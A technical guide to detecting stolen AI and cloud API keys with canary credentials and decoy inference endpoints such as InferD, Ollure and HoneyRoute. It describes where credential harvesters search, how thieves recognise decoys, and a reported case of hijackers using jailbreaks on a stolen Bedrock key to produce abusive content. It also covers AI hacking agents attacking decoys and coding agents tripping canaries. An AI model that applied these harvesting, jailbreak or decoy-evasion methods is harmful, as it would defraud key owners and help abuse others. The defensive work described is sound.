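
#### A key to the owner's own gateway

An organisation that runs a gateway can issue a key for a fictitious application and watch for it in the gateway's log. Tracebit's *How do I detect the theft of an API key?* recommends starting with keys that a company issues itself, because the company then controls every step from the call to the alert. The gateway can record the caller's address and the full request, refuse the call, and send an alert within seconds. Calls made with the key cost the organisation nothing because they never reach a paid model.

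The gateway must log which key was used before it refuses the call, and the owner should test that it does. For keys that a company issues itself, Grafana Labs advises logging an identifier and never the key. Otherwise, thieves could steal keys from the log too.

Many gateways accept connections only from inside the organisation's network, so a thief who tries the canary key from elsewhere can't connect and triggers no alert. Opening the gateway to the internet just for a canary would not be worth the risk, because the gateway holds the real provider keys.

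#### A configuration file that points to a decoy

Many AI tools read the model server's address from a setting stored next to the key. If a defender puts a decoy endpoint's address there, beside a made-up key, a thief who loads the whole configuration sends their first prompt to the defender.

In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser applies the idea to MCP servers, which give AI agents access to tools and data. He adds a decoy server to the agent's configuration file and disables it, so the owner's agent never connects but an intruder who reads the file might. He also describes hostnames that raise an alert when a computer looks them up. If each file contains a different hostname, the lookup shows which file leaked, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

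But a thief who collects keys in bulk may discard the decoy address. Software that searches thousands of files for strings in OpenAI's format will probably test them all at OpenAI. The owner can detect this too by pairing the decoy address with a real key from an empty project, because any use of that key will appear in the provider's usage figures.

#### A canary from a vendor

Some vendors issue decoy API keys and handle the alerts. Tracebit's *Canary credentials and artifacts that attackers can’t resist* lists decoy keys for "AWS, Azure, GCP and more", without naming OpenAI or Anthropic. A vendor offering decoy OpenAI or Anthropic keys would face the same limits as the owner. According to Tracebit, detection with other companies' keys depends on whether the provider lets a customer monitor a particular key separately.

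For most owners, the cheapest way to protect a provider key is to put an AWS canary in the same file. The Tokyo thief hrbrmstr described was looking for AI keys, but he tried the AWS credentials he found within seconds. A thief who wants only OpenAI keys will ignore the canary, and the most direct way to detect him is a real OpenAI key in an empty project. An organisation with a gateway should also add a gateway key, because it gives the most detail about an intruder already inside the network.

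### Choosing a tool

Thinkst's free website is one of the best places to make a first canary. The user picks a type of decoy, enters an email address and a reminder of where the decoy will go, and downloads a credentials file. Thinkst owns the AWS account behind the key, so the user doesn't need one. The commercial version can create keys in bulk and give each an expiry date, such as six months ahead.

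ggcanary gives the owner control of the account, at the cost of more work. It relies on Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from written descriptions, and handles only AWS keys. Adding a canary means adding a line to a file and running Terraform again, and alerts go out by email, Slack or a connection to another system. An index that last checked the project in July 2024 gave May 2023 as the date of its latest code change. Its instructions also call for Python 3.8, which Python's developers no longer support. Anyone who adopts it should expect to maintain it, and should check that its canary users have an explicit denial as well as an absence of permissions.

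Tracebit focuses on temporary AWS credentials and automatic renewal. Its paid service also covers Azure and Google Cloud. Tracebit's *Using deception to catch Shai-Hulud* describes the free Community Edition, which includes AWS session tokens, server login keys, browser cookies and decoy passwords, and sends alerts by email. Tracebit (2026) also published an add-on that puts AWS canaries into GitHub's automated builds.

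| Tool | Key types | Delay for an AWS alert | Upkeep | Who runs the alerting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkst, free or commercial | AWS keys and dozens of other decoys | 2 to 30 minutes | Little; replace keys after use | Thinkst, in its own AWS account |
| ggcanary | AWS keys only | CloudTrail's, about 5 minutes | The owner maintains the code and the account | The owner |
| Tracebit | Temporary AWS credentials, Azure, Google Cloud, cookies and others | CloudTrail's plus a few seconds | Mostly automatic after setup | Tracebit |
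| Self-built | Anything whose use the owner can see, including provider and gateway keys | CloudTrail's, about 5 minutes | Highest | The owner |

The last column matters if an intruder takes over the owner's AWS accounts, because they may be able to switch off alerts that run there but not alerts that run at a vendor. But thieves can learn to recognize a vendor's account as a source of canaries. Grafana Labs tried Thinkst's free and open-source versions, then moved to the paid one, partly to get canaries that thieves can't detect. It now has tens of thousands in place.

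### How thieves recognise canaries, and the repairs

Thinkst considers a canary to have failed only if a thief can identify it without alerting the owner. Most ways of doing this depend on what the thief can see in the file.

The most serious giveaway is an issuing account that is known to be used for canaries. Research from October 2023 showed that an AWS key contains the number of the account that issued it, so a thief can learn the number without contacting AWS. Some tools compare that number with a list of accounts that vendors use for canaries. Grafana Labs reports that TruffleHog recognises Thinkst's free keys this way and doesn't call AWS with them, but that it did test the paid keys that caught the intruder. An organisation can avoid this problem by issuing canaries from an account of its own that has no public connection with decoys, or by paying a vendor for keys that the common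 tools don't recognise. Because the lists change, the owner should run a current scanner over a spare canary from time to time.

Even an unlisted account can look suspicious if every other key and setting on the machine refers to a different account. An account within the owner's organisation is more plausible, especially if a nearby configuration file mentions its number in passing.

A credential's name can reveal that it is a canary. Grafana Labs recommends a label such as AWS_API_CREDS over CANARY_TOKEN_AWS, and the IAM user should be named with the same care because the identity check returns its name. The same applies to provider keys. OpenAI's *Beveiliging en API-sleutelveiligheid*, a Dutch index of its help pages, notes that a caller can look up the user and organisation behind a key. Naming either one "honeypot-test" would reveal the decoy to anyone who checks.

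A canary can also stand out because it is the wrong type of key, such as a lone permanent key on an engineer's laptop in a company that has moved to temporary credentials. Several red teamers, who break into companies with permission to test their defences, have told Tracebit that they often assume permanent keys are canaries and leave them until the end of a job. The owner should use the same type of credential as the real programs on that machine, and replace it as often as the real ones are replaced.

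Researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the decoy web addresses and files that a hosted service produces. Zeltser suggests running the open-source version of Canarytokens on the owner's servers when the stakes are high, or at least surrounding the decoy with realistic content.

Suspicion can be useful even when it prevents an alert, because an intruder who hesitates over every key works more slowly. Shubham Shah, a penetration tester quoted in Dark Reading's *Credential Canaries Create Minefield for Attackers*, said that canaries had made him "very hesitant to use credentials" he found. But thieves who collect AI keys in bulk mostly use software to judge them, and software can check an account number against a list far more easily than it can tell whether a username sounds right. An owner with time for only one of these repairs should therefore start with the account.

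## Choosing where to plant canary credentials

Even a convincing canary is useless in a file that thieves never open. Thieves who collect keys in bulk use software that searches a built-in list of places, and researchers have captured some of these programs. Owners can plant canaries in the places on those lists, provided their own software won't use the canaries by mistake.

### What a credential harvester reads

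Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, describe a harvester, a program that collects credentials, which attackers sent to a decoy LiteLLM gateway between May and July 2026. LiteLLM has a feature for testing connections to outside tools, and a vulnerable version will run whatever command the test request contains. Three addresses sent 601 requests that tried to run the harvester this way. The decoy recorded the code without running it, and the researchers then worked out what it would have searched on a real gateway:

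- the environment variables of every running process, which are named settings that often hold keys. The harvester looks for about 80 names, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Azure, Slack and others, and gives priority to LiteLLM's processes
- the gateway's configuration file, whose location it reads from the command that started LiteLLM
- folders such as /run/secrets, where container software places secret files for a program to read
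- any value that starts like a known key, whatever its name, in about two dozen formats such as OpenAI's sk-proj- and Anthropic's sk-ant-api03-
- cloud identity services, which give a machine temporary credentials for its owner's cloud account
- secret managers, which store an organisation's keys centrally, including HashiCorp Vault, Azure Key Vault and AWS Parameter Store

The harvester returns what it finds in its reply to the attacker's request, so a firewall that looks for suspicious outbound connections would miss the theft. A canary among the stolen keys could still expose it when someone tries to use the canary.

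A second version, which arrived three days after the first, could also get credentials from Azure's identity service and search Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The first version came from a mobile network in Tunisia and the second from two rented servers in Germany, so the senders may have been different people using the same software. Since the list of places a harvester searches can grow within days, an owner should plant canaries in each type of place, not just at the exact paths listed in one harvester.

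The study can't show whether these attackers test the keys they collect, because the harvester never ran. The list of places is more dependable, since other thieves search many of the same places. The thief in hrbrmstr's report requested cloud credential files and AI tools' settings. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP hid malware in several developer tools, including LiteLLM, and Tracebit reports that the malware took cloud credentials and SSH keys, which log a user in to a server.

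### Developer machines and AI coding tools

An AWS canary belongs in .aws/credentials, the file where AWS's tools keep keys and where malware looks for them. The file can hold several named profiles. Tracebit advises against making the canary the default profile on an engineer's machine, because any AWS command that doesn't name a profile would use it. Zeltser suggests a profile called "backup", or a separate file called credentials.legacy. The default profile is fairly safe on the laptop of a finance chief who never uses AWS.

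AI tools' settings files are also a good place for canaries. Zeltser's decoy tool server, which the owner's agent never contacts, can have an AWS canary in its settings. In Claude Code, the owner adds the server to .mcp.json and disables it by listing its name under disabledMcpjsonServers in settings.json. The canary can then detect a thief who copies the file and tests its keys without contacting the decoy server.

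Thieves may also find keys in saved AI conversations, because developers sometimes paste them there. tl;dr sec's *AI-powered Honeypots, GitHub Action Canaries, Microsoft’s Agentic Security Scanner* describes ghosttype, a program that searches the histories of Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and ChatGPT's desktop app, and uses TruffleHog to test the keys it finds. Ghosttype shows that such a search is easy, but it was built for penetration testers and isn't evidence that thieves often search this way. To cover this source, an owner can put a canary in an old conversation that nobody will resume.

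The owner's own coding agent is the most likely cause of a false alarm on these machines. Tracebit warns that coding agents read everything they can reach, including canaries. Reading an AWS key in a file doesn't raise an alert, but an agent whose AWS command fails might try another profile and set off the canary. The owner can tell the agent not to use the backup profile. The instruction shouldn't explain why, because a thief may read it too.

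### Code repositories and their stored secrets

In a private repository, the canary should look like something a developer left behind. Zeltser's example is a file called terraform.tfvars.bak, apparently a backup of settings, in a repository that actually uses Terraform. The organisation's own secret scanner is the main source of false alarms if it tests the keys it finds. Security staff should know the scanner's address so they can recognise the alerts it triggers.

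Public code is a poor place for a canary. Grafana Labs recommends limiting canaries there because automated scanners find and test them. An alert would show only that someone had read a public file.

GitHub can also store secrets privately, separate from the code, even for public repositories. It supplies them to GitHub Actions, which builds and tests software automatically. A workflow file lists the steps, and a temporary machine called a runner usually carries them out.

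A canary in GitHub's secret store catches only some thieves. A workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it, according to GitHub's *Secrets*, and the service clears secrets the workflow doesn't use from the runner's memory, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*. Malware that copies the memory will therefore miss a canary that no workflow mentions. An owner can expose the canary to this malware by passing it to a workflow step as an environment variable under a name that no program uses.

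Thieves who can add their own workflow may get the canary even if no existing workflow mentions it. A workflow can request every secret at once, and GitHub warns that the runner then receives all the organisation and repository secrets available to it. The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026) describes a campaign in which thieves planted more than 13,500 branches, or parallel copies of code, across 850 compromised accounts and extracted secrets through workflow logs. Canaries in the secret store are well suited to detecting this kind of theft, and are unlikely to be used by accident as long as no legitimate workflow mentions them.

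#### One canary for the organisation or one per repository

An organisation-level canary is a single stored secret that many repositories share. The owner can make it available to all repositories, only the private ones or a chosen list. Choosing all repositories covers new ones automatically. Because the key is shared, though, an alert doesn't show which copy leaked.

Repository-level canaries solve this problem, but somebody has to create one for every new repository. GitHub allows 1,000 organisation secrets and 100 in each repository, so there is usually enough room for canaries.

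Organisations that can automate the work should use both shared and individual canaries, as Grafana Labs does, because the shared canary also covers repositories that somebody forgot. The two kinds need different names, because GitHub gives a workflow the repository's secret when the names match. An owner with little time should start with the shared canary, then add individual ones to repositories that hold provider keys or publish software.

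### Automated builds

Build systems download and run other people's code while holding the owner's keys. Tracebit responded to the TeamPCP thefts by making a GitHub Action, a ready-made workflow step that requests new AWS and SSH canaries at the start of each run. It puts them in the usual credential files and the runner's memory, and sets the AWS canary as environment variables. If someone uses a canary, the alert identifies the repository, workflow, job, version of the code and individual run.

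The build step that plants the canary credentials must run before any code the owner doesn't control, including the installation of outside packages. If the build also uses AWS, the owner should check that its other steps still log in with the real credentials. The owner should also specify the exact version of the planting step. Tracebit reports that attackers who compromised Trivy, a security scanner, pointed more than 75 of its version labels at malicious code, so workflows that relied on those labels ran it.

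Tracebit tested the step by repeating the Trivy attack. The malicious code found the canaries in the runner's memory, and an alert followed. But Tracebit had altered the code to make an identity check, so the test shows that the malware would have taken the canaries but doesn't show whether TeamPCP would have tried them. Tracebit says TeamPCP's LiteLLM malware tried the AWS keys it found on AWS's secret managers, which is better evidence that the group would have.

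Like other short-lived canaries, those issued by Tracebit's workflow step miss a thief who waits until they expire. They also miss a thief who adds a workflow without that step. A canary in GitHub's secret store covers both cases.

Tracebit offers the step free for up to ten repositories, with no limit for public open-source projects. Those projects can also get decoy package-publishing credentials, which raise an alert when someone presents them to a fake package registry. Tracebit's automatic setup needs permission to write to code and workflow files, although it only proposes a change for the owner to approve. Owners who don't want to grant this permission can add the step by hand.

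### Gateways

A gateway needs canaries in several places because thieves search it in several ways. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that intruders on Wiz's decoys looked for /app/litellm_config.yaml, /etc/litellm/.env and a configuration file in the user's home folder. The simplest canary is an AWS key in whichever of these files the real gateway doesn't use. Another canary can go in the folder where secrets are mounted.

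Environment variables need more care. AWS's software automatically uses a key stored under the standard variable names, so a gateway that calls Bedrock might use the canary and fail. Unusual names avoid this but may make the canary less useful, because a thief needs both the key ID and its secret. A harvester can recognise the key ID by its first letters, but the secret has no fixed beginning, so the harvester may miss it under an unusual name.

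One solution is to run a program that does nothing and give it the canary under the standard names. The gateway won't use the canary, but a harvester that reads every process can find it. The program should run under the same user and in the same container as the gateway, or the harvester may not be able to read it. On Kubernetes, Tracebit's *Detect breaches across your AWS environment* offers to place decoy session tokens inside running containers.

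A provider canary, such as a real OpenAI key from an empty project, can go in a similar variable. It shouldn't go in the gateway's list of working models, because some gateways test every model on the list and would set off the alert themselves.

### Storage buckets and secret managers

The harvester also requests the gateway's own cloud credentials and uses them to open secret managers. Those credentials are real, so the next chance to detect the thief is in the secret manager. A decoy entry there can raise an alert as soon as someone reads it. If the entry contains an AWS canary key, trying that key raises a second alert.

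A decoy works only if the thief has permission to read it. If the gateway can read only secrets whose names start with "gateway/", the decoy's name should start that way too. AWS has two services for storing secrets, Parameter Store and Secrets Manager. The captured harvester searched Parameter Store, and TeamPCP's LiteLLM malware searched both, so it makes sense to put a decoy in each.

Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a free tool that creates such decoys, along with fake storage buckets and databases. The tool reads the names of the owner's existing resources and uses Google's Gemini to suggest similar ones. The owner must therefore share the resources' names, but not their contents, with outside companies. AWS charges $0.40 a month for each entry in Secrets Manager, and Thinkst puts the typical total below $10 a month.

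Zeltser suggests putting a README file in a storage bucket and presenting an AWS canary in it as the administrator's diagnostic key. CloudTrail logs reads of files in a bucket only if the owner turns on the data events option. Otherwise, the owner won't know that someone opened the file, but will still get an alert if that person uses the key.

Backup jobs, inventory scripts and security scanners may read every secret or file they can reach. After planting a decoy, the owner should let each of these programs run once, then exclude from the alert rule only the identities of those that triggered an alert.

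Tracebit tested decoys of this kind in 951 attacks by AI agents on a live AWS environment. Of the agents that gained administrator access, 95.9% touched a canary before their first critical action. This supports putting decoys among cloud resources, although Tracebit sells decoys and designed the test. The figure might be lower in an environment with fewer canaries.

### How many canaries are enough

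More canaries improve the chance of an alert if a thief tests only some of the stolen secrets. Suppose he takes n secrets, of which c are canaries, and tests k of them at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k secrets from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain no canary. The chance of at least one alert is therefore:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 3 of 40 secrets are canaries and the thief tests 10 secrets at random, he leaves 30 untested. The chance that he misses all three canaries is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or about 41%, so the chance of an alert is about 59%. If he tests all 40 secrets, the chance of an alert is 100%.

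The table shows the chance of an alert for an owner with 37 real secrets.

| Canaries added | 1 secret tested | 10 tested | 20 tested | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 26% | 53% | 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 59% | 88% | 100% |
| 9 | 20% | 91% | over 99% | 100% |

Thieves who use software such as TruffleHog may well test every key of the types it recognises. If they do, a single canary of one of those types is enough to detect the theft, and extra ones mainly help to locate the leak.

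The formula assumes random testing, so it doesn't apply to a thief who tests only certain types of key. Suppose the 40 secrets include six OpenAI keys and all three canaries are AWS keys. For six random tests, the formula gives a 39% chance of an alert. If the thief tests only the six OpenAI keys, the chance is zero. Replacing one AWS canary with an OpenAI canary would raise the chance to 100%, provided he tests all the OpenAI keys. Owners should therefore calculate the chance separately for each type of key.

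A thief who skips accounts known to issue canaries reduces the chance of detection in the same way, since he won't use the canaries he recognises. A thief's selection can also help the owner. Tracebit's example workflow names the canary's profile "administrator", and a thief looking for the most powerful key may try that one first.

### Thefts that canaries miss

Someone who steals a login session doesn't need a stored key, because they can open the model company's website as the owner and, if the account allows it, create a new key. Tracebit offers decoy browser cookies and passwords, but these work only if the thief tries them as well as the real session.

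Thieves can also copy a single key from memory. Wiz saw intruders get LiteLLM's master key, which wasn't in any file, from the running program. Canaries elsewhere on the machine don't help if the thief takes only that key. One key can be worth a lot. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) reports one such loss at METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

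Other thieves use the victim's gateway without taking its keys. On decoys that still had LiteLLM's default master key, Wiz saw attackers send a prompt asking the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helps them decide whether to steal the provider keys or just use the gateway at the owner's expense. Attackers who just use the gateway don't need to look for stored keys, so the owner would have to notice them in the gateway's own logs.

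A thief may also want the code rather than the keys inside it. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that someone used a stolen GitHub token to copy about 170 private repositories belonging to CrowdSec, a security company.

The same thing happened to Grafana Labs, despite its tens of thousands of canaries. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), staff missed one real credential when they replaced those exposed in an attack on 11 May. An intruder used it to start copying repositories on 14 May, and the security team found out about 43 hours later from a ransom demand. An extortionist who has the code can threaten to publish it without trying any of the keys in it.

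## Building a decoy inference endpoint

A decoy endpoint can detect thieves who never touch a canary credential, but only if it looks like a working server. Its builder first has to decide whether a real model will answer the prompts. Owners who only want an alert don't need a real model, and are safer using prewritten answers.

### Whether to run a real model

Hammouchi and Lenzini argue against running a real model behind the decoy, mainly because attackers could use it for their own tasks. A real model also costs money to run, its reply times vary in ways an attacker can measure, and it answers the same prompt differently each time, so researchers can't easily reproduce an exchange. InferD, the decoy software that caught the credential harvester they describe, instead answers from response pools, which are sets of replies written in advance.

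The point about delay is the weakest, because a genuine model server's response time also varies. Attackers have more reason to be suspicious if the speed doesn't fit the model, for example if a small model served under a large model's name answers too quickly.

A decoy connected to a working model can be used to produce abusive material. In 2024 the security company Permiso leaked one of its own AWS keys on GitHub, gave it access to working Bedrock models, and recorded every prompt and reply. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that someone took the key within minutes. According to SC Media, heavy use began about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* traces them to a sexual role-play service whose operator used jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Some of the conversations involved child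 sexual abuse. Permiso learned what the thief's business was, which it might not have learned if the decoy had returned stored answers, but its own account produced the material.

Hijackers can also use a model to attack other people. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who, in spring 2026, used Zenity's decoy endpoints as the AI model for hacking tools.

The best evidence for using a real model comes from *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), which tests decoys that use an LLM to write their replies. AI hacking agents attack decoys of 16 web applications, with goals such as changing an administrator's password. The test measures how many requests an agent sends, how often it recognises the decoy, how long replies take and how much each side spends. The agents also attack real versions of the applications, which shows whether they are competent and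 how often they mistake a real application for a decoy. Each decoy must also pass the ordinary functional tests for the application it imitates.

The attacking agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the LLM decoys, against 30.7 to decoys that followed simple rules. They recognised the LLM decoys about a quarter of the time and the rule-based ones far more often. The agents also cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the decoys, on average. The LLM decoys' main weakness was slow replies. Median reply times ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds depending on the model, and the agents repeatedly cited the delay as a reason for suspicion.

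These results carry over only partly to AI services, which Vero and colleagues didn't test. The LLM decoys' main weakness, a delay of several seconds, would matter less because it looks odd on a login page but normal for a chatbot. Their main advantage, longer visits, would also matter less to an owner who wants an alert, because the first request is enough to raise one. Longer visits help research into attackers' methods, but a thief who came for free access to a model would spend much of the visit on his own work at the owner's expense.

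A real model therefore suits a research team that has a hard spending limit, someone watching the prompts, and a plan for handling illegal content. A compromise is to store answers to routine requests and use a model for the rest. In one Honeyval comparison, this barely changed how often an agent recognised the decoy (41% against 38%). It did make replies slower, because another model had to sort the requests.

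### InferD's stored answers

InferD imitates 14 services. Nine, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, are programs that people run on their own servers and that strangers find by scanning for open ports. The other five, such as the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini interfaces, normally require a key or login. Hammouchi and Lenzini separate the two groups because each attracts a different kind of caller.

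For every request, InferD records the contents and the caller's address, compares any key with its list of planted keys, and checks for signs of an attack, such as embedded code or an unexpected web address. It then picks a stored answer for the service the caller asked for, changes a few details and sends it.

The pools hold 40 to 60 answers to prompts and 15 to 20 versions of the list of available models. The details that change include token counts, request numbers and a few words of the text. For an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, InferD returns a stored list of the right length.

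Some of the imitated services appear to have known security flaws. For instance, the fake Ollama server accepts requests to download a model from any address, and InferD records the address without contacting it. AI agents can also connect, list the available tools and try to use them over several requests. InferD records each attempted tool call without running it.

#### Planted keys and markers

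InferD can recognise its own planted keys when someone presents them, and it puts a marker, a unique string with no other purpose, in some of its replies to callers who use those keys. If the marker appears in a later request, Hammouchi and Lenzini take this as evidence that a model has processed the stolen output and passed it on. However, chat programs commonly resend the whole conversation with each new prompt, so a marker that returns in the same conversation may show only that the caller's program keeps a history. The marker is stronger evidence if it appears in a new conversation, from a different address or inside a rewritten text.

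Nobody used a planted key during the eight-week trial, and no marker came back. The researchers hadn't put any keys where thieves would collect them, so the trial couldn't show how well either method works. An owner who wants to use these methods has to plant the keys as well as run the server.

Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI, Part 1* describes a decoy that gives out canary keys in fake configuration files, so the owner doesn't have to plant them elsewhere. The decoy records each key it issues and raises an alert if a caller later presents one. The files can also contain a unique web address that triggers a report when someone opens it. The post gives no results.

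### Ollure's imitation of a single server

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a decoy that imitates the interface of one program, Ollama, in more detail. Ollure has two versions. The simple version returns correctly formatted replies and error messages, but its list of models never changes and every prompt gets a fixed answer.

The fuller version stores each caller's session for 30 minutes after the last request, so a model that the caller asks it to download will then appear in its model list. It identifies callers by the combination of network address and user-agent, so a thief who keeps changing user-agents, as the one hrbrmstr recorded did, will look like a new caller each time.

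The fuller version also answers common test prompts. It has a list of prompts with prepared answers and two rules for prompts that vary. If a caller asks it to repeat a word, it returns that word. If the prompt contains a simple sum, it calculates the result. Sums made up most of the prompts that Ollure received, so these rules can answer many prompts without a model.

To make the timing realistic, Elzer and colleagues called each function of a real Ollama server ten times and based Ollure's delays on the results.

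| Request | Delay |
|---|---|
| Most requests that don't involve a prompt | 91 to 152 milliseconds |
| Answering a prompt, start-up stage | 281 to 357 milliseconds |
| Answering a prompt, processing stage | 2.1 to 2.9 seconds |
| Switching to a model that isn't in memory | a further 52 to 54 seconds |
| Downloading a model already on the server, or one that runs in the cloud | 0.5 to 2 seconds |
| Downloading a new model | from 22 seconds, rising with size, to 512 seconds for 8 billion parameters |

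A real server takes time to load a large model into memory before it can answer, so a decoy that switches instantly between several large models is not believable.

Over 84 days, similar numbers of addresses contacted the fuller version (1,859) and the simple one (1,799). Callers returned to the fuller version slightly more often (69% against 63%). The simple version is therefore good enough for raising alerts, and the extra work is useful mainly to owners who want to see what callers do next.

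The code for both InferD and Ollure is public. Ollure is the easier choice for detecting people looking for Ollama servers, while InferD covers more kinds of software. Inside a private network, the decoy should imitate software the organisation runs, because an intruder may be suspicious of an Ollama server in a company that uses only vLLM.

### Keeping attackers from using the decoy

A badly built decoy can become a tool for attackers. Cowrie, a widely used decoy login server, imitates two download commands. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a flaw in Cowrie versions before 2.9.0 that let these commands send real requests to other computers without a rate limit. Attackers could use the decoy to flood someone else's server.

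The most important precaution is never to run anything a caller submits. The decoy shouldn't execute code, open a web address, load a model file or carry out a tool call, even to make a reply more convincing. When it answers arithmetic prompts, it should accept only numbers and basic operations, and reject very long sums. Python's eval function is the quickest way to work out a sum, but it will also run any code the caller puts in the prompt.

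#### Blocking outward connections

An egress rule protects other people if the decoy has a bug. InferD runs all its services under one unprivileged user account, and the firewall stops that account from opening connections to other machines. The decoy can still reply to callers, because they opened the connection. On Linux, for an account named "decoy", the rules look like this:

```
iptables  -I OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner decoy \
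  -m conntrack --ctstate NEW ! -d 127.0.0.1 -j DROP
ip6tables -I OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner decoy \
  -m conntrack --ctstate NEW ! -d ::1 -j DROP
```

The first rule covers IPv4 addresses and the second covers IPv6. Both exempt the machine's own address, because InferD receives some of its traffic through another program on the same machine. The owner should save the rules so that they survive a restart, then test them by logging in as the decoy's user and trying to open a website, which should fail.

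These rules work for a container only if it shares the host's network, as InferD's does. Traffic from a container with its own network takes a different path through the firewall, so the rules would not match it. The account also has to have the same numeric ID inside the container and on the host.

Hammouchi and Lenzini say that no bug in the decoy's services can get around the rule. This is true only while the attacker is confined to the decoy's account, because someone who gains administrator rights can delete the rule. A second block in the cloud company's firewall, outside the machine, covers that case. The machine should hold no real keys or data and run no other services. A separate account can send the logs to a log server, through an exception that allows connections only to that server.

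#### Recording the right address

The caller's address is one of the most useful parts of an alert, but a common setup can lose it. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that standard container port mapping replaces every caller's address with that of the container's gateway. This produces no error, so the logs look complete even though every visitor seems to come from the same place. Running the container on the host's network avoids this. Not every container setup has the problem, so the owner should connect from a machine with a known address and check that the decoy records it correctly.

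InferD puts a proxy in front of its imitations of commercial services to handle encrypted connections. Connections then reach the decoy from the proxy's address instead of the caller's, so the proxy passes on the caller's address in the X-Forwarded-For header. Any caller can forge this header, so InferD uses it only when the connection comes from its own proxy.

The owner also has to know when the decoy stops working. Cordeiro and colleagues froze Conpot, a decoy that imitates industrial equipment, with a single malformed message. Its ports still accepted connections, so a basic check reported it as healthy, and its log showed nothing. A scheduled check should send a real prompt, then confirm that an answer came back and the request was logged.

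### Diverting requests from a production service

Unlike InferD and Ollure, which have no legitimate users, *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) puts a decoy model behind a production service and sends it the requests that look malicious. Before any model answers a request, a small program converts the text into numbers and runs seven classifiers, which score it for different kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks, malicious code and attempts to exhaust the service. If any score is too high, the decoy answers.

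In a test with 61 malicious and 42 harmless requests, the program caught 91.8% of the malicious ones and typically added 38 milliseconds of delay. About 10% of the requests it flagged were harmless, which works out to six of the 42. Jin also reports no false alarms at a detection rate of 95%. The two results can't both come from the same combined scores, so the second may have been calculated separately for each kind of attack.

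HoneyRoute did best against a flood of requests. Jin sent 150 attack requests and 100 ordinary ones, and the program diverted every attack to the decoy, along with seven of the ordinary requests. The production model's token use fell by 97.8%, from 708,077 to 15,351. The net saving is smaller because the decoy model also costs something to run.

Another model judged that the decoy's answers to harmless requests meant the same as the production model's in 92.9% of cases. Agreement fell to 7.6% when Jin added a fake credential to every answer. It recovered to 88.9% when the decoy offered the credential only in reply to suspicious requests and worked it naturally into the text. The production model had only 8 billion parameters and the decoy had 9 billion, so the result doesn't show that a cheap decoy can pass for a leading model.

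#### The cost of misrouting a customer

In a test of only 30 legitimate questions about defending computer systems, such as how to strengthen a firewall, the program initially diverted nine. A further classifier trained on similar questions reduced this to one. In a larger test, the program also wrongly flagged 43 harmless technical questions in Chinese.

A misrouted customer may get a worse answer, and the service may file the conversation as an attack. The customer may also get a fake credential, since 38.7% of the harmless requests in one test looked suspicious enough to trigger one. If the customer tries the credential, the owner gets a false alarm. Jin's ethics statement says nothing changes for benign users, but that can't be true for those the program misroutes.

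HoneyRoute is also poorly suited to detecting stolen access. It classifies prompts by their content, and someone who buys cheap access from a thief may ask ordinary questions. An owner with a gateway can use a more reliable rule and send a request to the decoy only if it carries a canary key. Customers don't have that key, so the gateway won't send their requests to the decoy.

### What gives a decoy away

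Using a real model in a decoy would fix only some of the decoy's faults. *SoK* (2025), a survey by Bridges and colleagues, lists several that would remain, including unusual open ports, unrealistic timing and a lack of real outgoing traffic.

**Timing.** Without added delays, a decoy returns a long answer in milliseconds, while a real model may need several seconds. Ollure's delays fix this most obvious problem, but they don't vary with the length of the answer, and switching to a small model takes as long as switching to a large one. A better decoy would send the text in pieces at a plausible speed for each model. At 30 tokens a second, a 150-token answer should take five seconds after the initial delay.

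**Repetition.** A pool runs into trouble sooner than its size suggests. If a decoy picks at random from 50 answers, the chance of at least one repeat in n requests is:

1 − (50/50 × 49/50 × 48/50 × … × (51 − n)/50)

If the decoy picks each answer at random from a pool of fifty, a caller who sends ten requests has about a 62% chance of getting a repeat. Changing a few words makes the repeat less obvious, but a caller who compares the answers may still notice. Shuffling the pool for each caller and going through it in order prevents repeats until the fifty-first request.

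**Failure to reason.** A decoy can't solve a new problem with stored answers. Rules can handle the most common tests, and a builder could extend Ollure's rules to reverse a string of letters or recall a word from earlier in the conversation, both of which callers asked for. The decoy will still fail harder tests, and the owner has to accept that. By the time a caller has set one, the decoy has recorded the caller's address and the test itself, which is enough for an alert.

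Some callers put a unique web address in a request and watch whether the server contacts it. Elzer and colleagues recorded several such attempts. A safe decoy will always fail this test because it does not contact outside addresses, but it can return the error a real server gives when a connection times out. That error is plausible because some real servers are also behind strict firewalls.

**Inconsistent memory.** The agents in Honeyval often cited replies that contradicted earlier ones. Ollure's session memory helps, but it keeps a separate list of models for each caller, whereas a real Ollama server has one list for everybody. An attacker could detect the difference by downloading a model from one address and looking for it from another. A shared list would fix this, but visitors would then see one another's changes.

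**Names and certificates.** A decoy doesn't have OpenAI's addresses or security certificate, so it is less believable as OpenAI's own server than as a company gateway that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, as many gateways do. A machine's name can also reveal the decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) excluded 20 of 60 runs from one analysis because the AI attacker had looked up the name of the decoy's container, which included the word "trap".

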